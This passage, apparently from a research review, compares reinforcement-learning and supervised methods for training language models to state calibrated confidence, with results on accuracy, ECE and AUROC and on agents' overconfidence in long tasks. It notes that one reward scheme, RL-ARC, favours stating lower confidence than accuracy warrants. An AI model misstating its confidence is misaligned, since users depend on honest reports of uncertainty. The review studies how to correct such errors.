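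The separation still helped. On five mathematics tests, removing it lowered DCPO's accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised its ECE from 0.128 to 0.258. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later compared the same methods on seven mathematics tests, averaging three training runs. Both papers used Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy, Ma and colleagues | ECE, Ma and colleagues | Accuracy, Fan and colleagues | ECE, Fan and colleagues |
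|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 70.6% | 0.199 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 68.2% | 0.159 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 72.2% | 0.217 |

In both studies, RLCR was slightly less accurate than GRPO, and DCPO was about four points more accurate than RLCR. But DCPO lost its calibration advantage in the second study, where it had the highest ECE of the three methods. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, which makes the most striking gap that Ma and colleagues report, 41.6% accuracy for DCPO against 32.8% for RLCR, less convincing.

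Damani and colleagues also tried training a model to answer first and to report its confidence afterwards. They took a finished RLVR model and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. The model kept its accuracy, but its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, compared with 0.69 when one model learned both skills together. They suspect that the RLVR model was a poor starting point because its outputs had already become less varied.

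### When a model writes only a few numbers

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can reinforce only the confidence values a model happens to write during training. A model that always writes 90% or 95% never receives the higher reward that 40% would sometimes bring. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes such a case. Over 437 steps of training with an RLCR-style reward, Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so this result doesn't rule out the method for that model. They switched to supervised training, which Xie and colleagues had also used to repair confidence. They taught the model to state the confidence indicated by its internal activity, and reached an ECE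 of 0.031 on the training subject.

Even when the numbers change, they may take only a few values. In one experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, a small model trained with RLCR wrote only 0, 0.1 or 0.2, though a larger one did not have this problem. Fan and colleagues add that sampling a number as text introduces noise. If the right confidence is 70% and a model writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half, its average Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it always wrote 70%.

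Their method, CREDO, therefore doesn't have the model write a number. It reserves two tokens, H and L, and calculates confidence from the probabilities the model gives them after its answer:

confidence = P(H)/(P(H) + P(L))

A calculated probability can take any value between 0 and 1. It also gives training a more direct signal. The slope of its squared error shows which way to move the probability and how strongly, whereas a reward for a written number shows only how well that number did.

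On mathematics, users could set 372 different confidence thresholds with CREDO, compared with 15 with RLCR. Among the half of answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 95.2% with RLCR. When Fan and colleagues trained models on code and tested them on mathematics, the ECE was 0.117 for CREDO and 0.170 for RLCR. During training, CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose outcome contradicts the model's confidence, and removing this weighting lowered accuracy.

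### Doubts about the reasoning

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) addresses overconfidence on unfamiliar subjects by asking a model to rate its confidence in its reasoning and in its answer separately. If the answer is right, the reward falls as the gap between the two ratings grows. If the answer is wrong, the model receives an extra penalty for confidence in its reasoning. The method is meant to make a model that doubts a step less confident in its conclusion.

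After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.16 on other subjects, compared with 0.20 for RLCR. Its accuracy was 47.3%, close to RLVR's 47.6% and slightly above RLCR's 46.0%. But its AUROC was 0.54, the same as RLCR's, so its confidence identified errors only slightly better than chance.

The reward also favours underconfidence. With both extra penalties at full weight, a model that is right 60% of the time earns the highest reward by stating about 48% confidence. Part of the improvement may come from lowering confidence on all answers, which helps on unfamiliar subjects because models tend to be overconfident there. However, Qwen3-8B's AUROC on other subjects rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69.

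### Several answers at once

A single answer with 40% confidence leaves out the other possible answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains a model to give three different answers, each with its own confidence. Given a patient's symptoms, for example, the model might answer tuberculosis at 40% and two other diagnoses at 30% each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty.

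On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could count as correct, this model covered more of the valid diagnoses than an ordinary RLCR model sampled three times, and used about a third as many tokens. Its first answer had an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.02 for ordinary RLCR, but was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55%.

On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, calibration was worse with three answers than with one: the ECE for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. In principle the reward should have corrected this, but the model did not produce lower totals often enough to learn from them.

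### Tuning the loss itself

Temperature scaling often fails on a new subject, so *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar adjustment into supervised training. The lower level of its method, CALM, trains the model with a log loss that includes adjustable temperatures and offsets for individual tokens. The upper level chooses those adjustments to make predictions on held-out questions as uncertain as possible. The model must still fit its training answers, which is meant to stop it from becoming uncertain about everything.

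Training four preference-tuned models with CALM on general instructions lowered the ECE of all four on multiple-choice questions. A Llama 3.1 model's ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.105, while temperature scaling raised it to 0.251. A Mistral model's ECE fell further, from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy also fell, from 59.8% to 51.6%. When the training questions came from the same source as the test, temperature scaling worked better than CALM for all four models.

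CALM's objective always pushes towards more uncertainty, regardless of how confident the model already is, so it suits models known to be overconfident. The researchers also picked the training settings that gave the lowest ECE, so the method still needed labelled examples to set the right amount of uncertainty.

### New subjects, long tasks and released models

All these methods train a model on its successes and failures on particular kinds of question, and the rewards don't guarantee calibration on other kinds. The monitors that Yax and colleagues trained relied on consistency when the topic was unfamiliar, so a model trained with calibration rewards may remain confident in errors it makes every time. Damani and colleagues suggest training on more varied data.

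Uncertainty is harder to report on long tasks, because an agent has to predict its later steps as well as judge its work so far. If each of 20 steps has an independent 95% chance of success, the whole task has only a 36% chance. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end their confidence had fallen to 65%, still 34 points too high.

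According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier calibration rewards apply only to single outputs, not to an agent's eventual success on a long task. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate calibrator on how the agent's confidence changes over a whole run. The calibrator improved both calibration and discrimination, and also worked on new tasks without retraining.

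The experiments with calibration rewards used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and they don't show whether developers train their released models this way. Outsiders have little evidence about this, because none of the recent technical reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed gave calibration results. Good calibration in a released model would not prove that its developer had used such rewards, since long reasoning can also make stated confidence more accurate.
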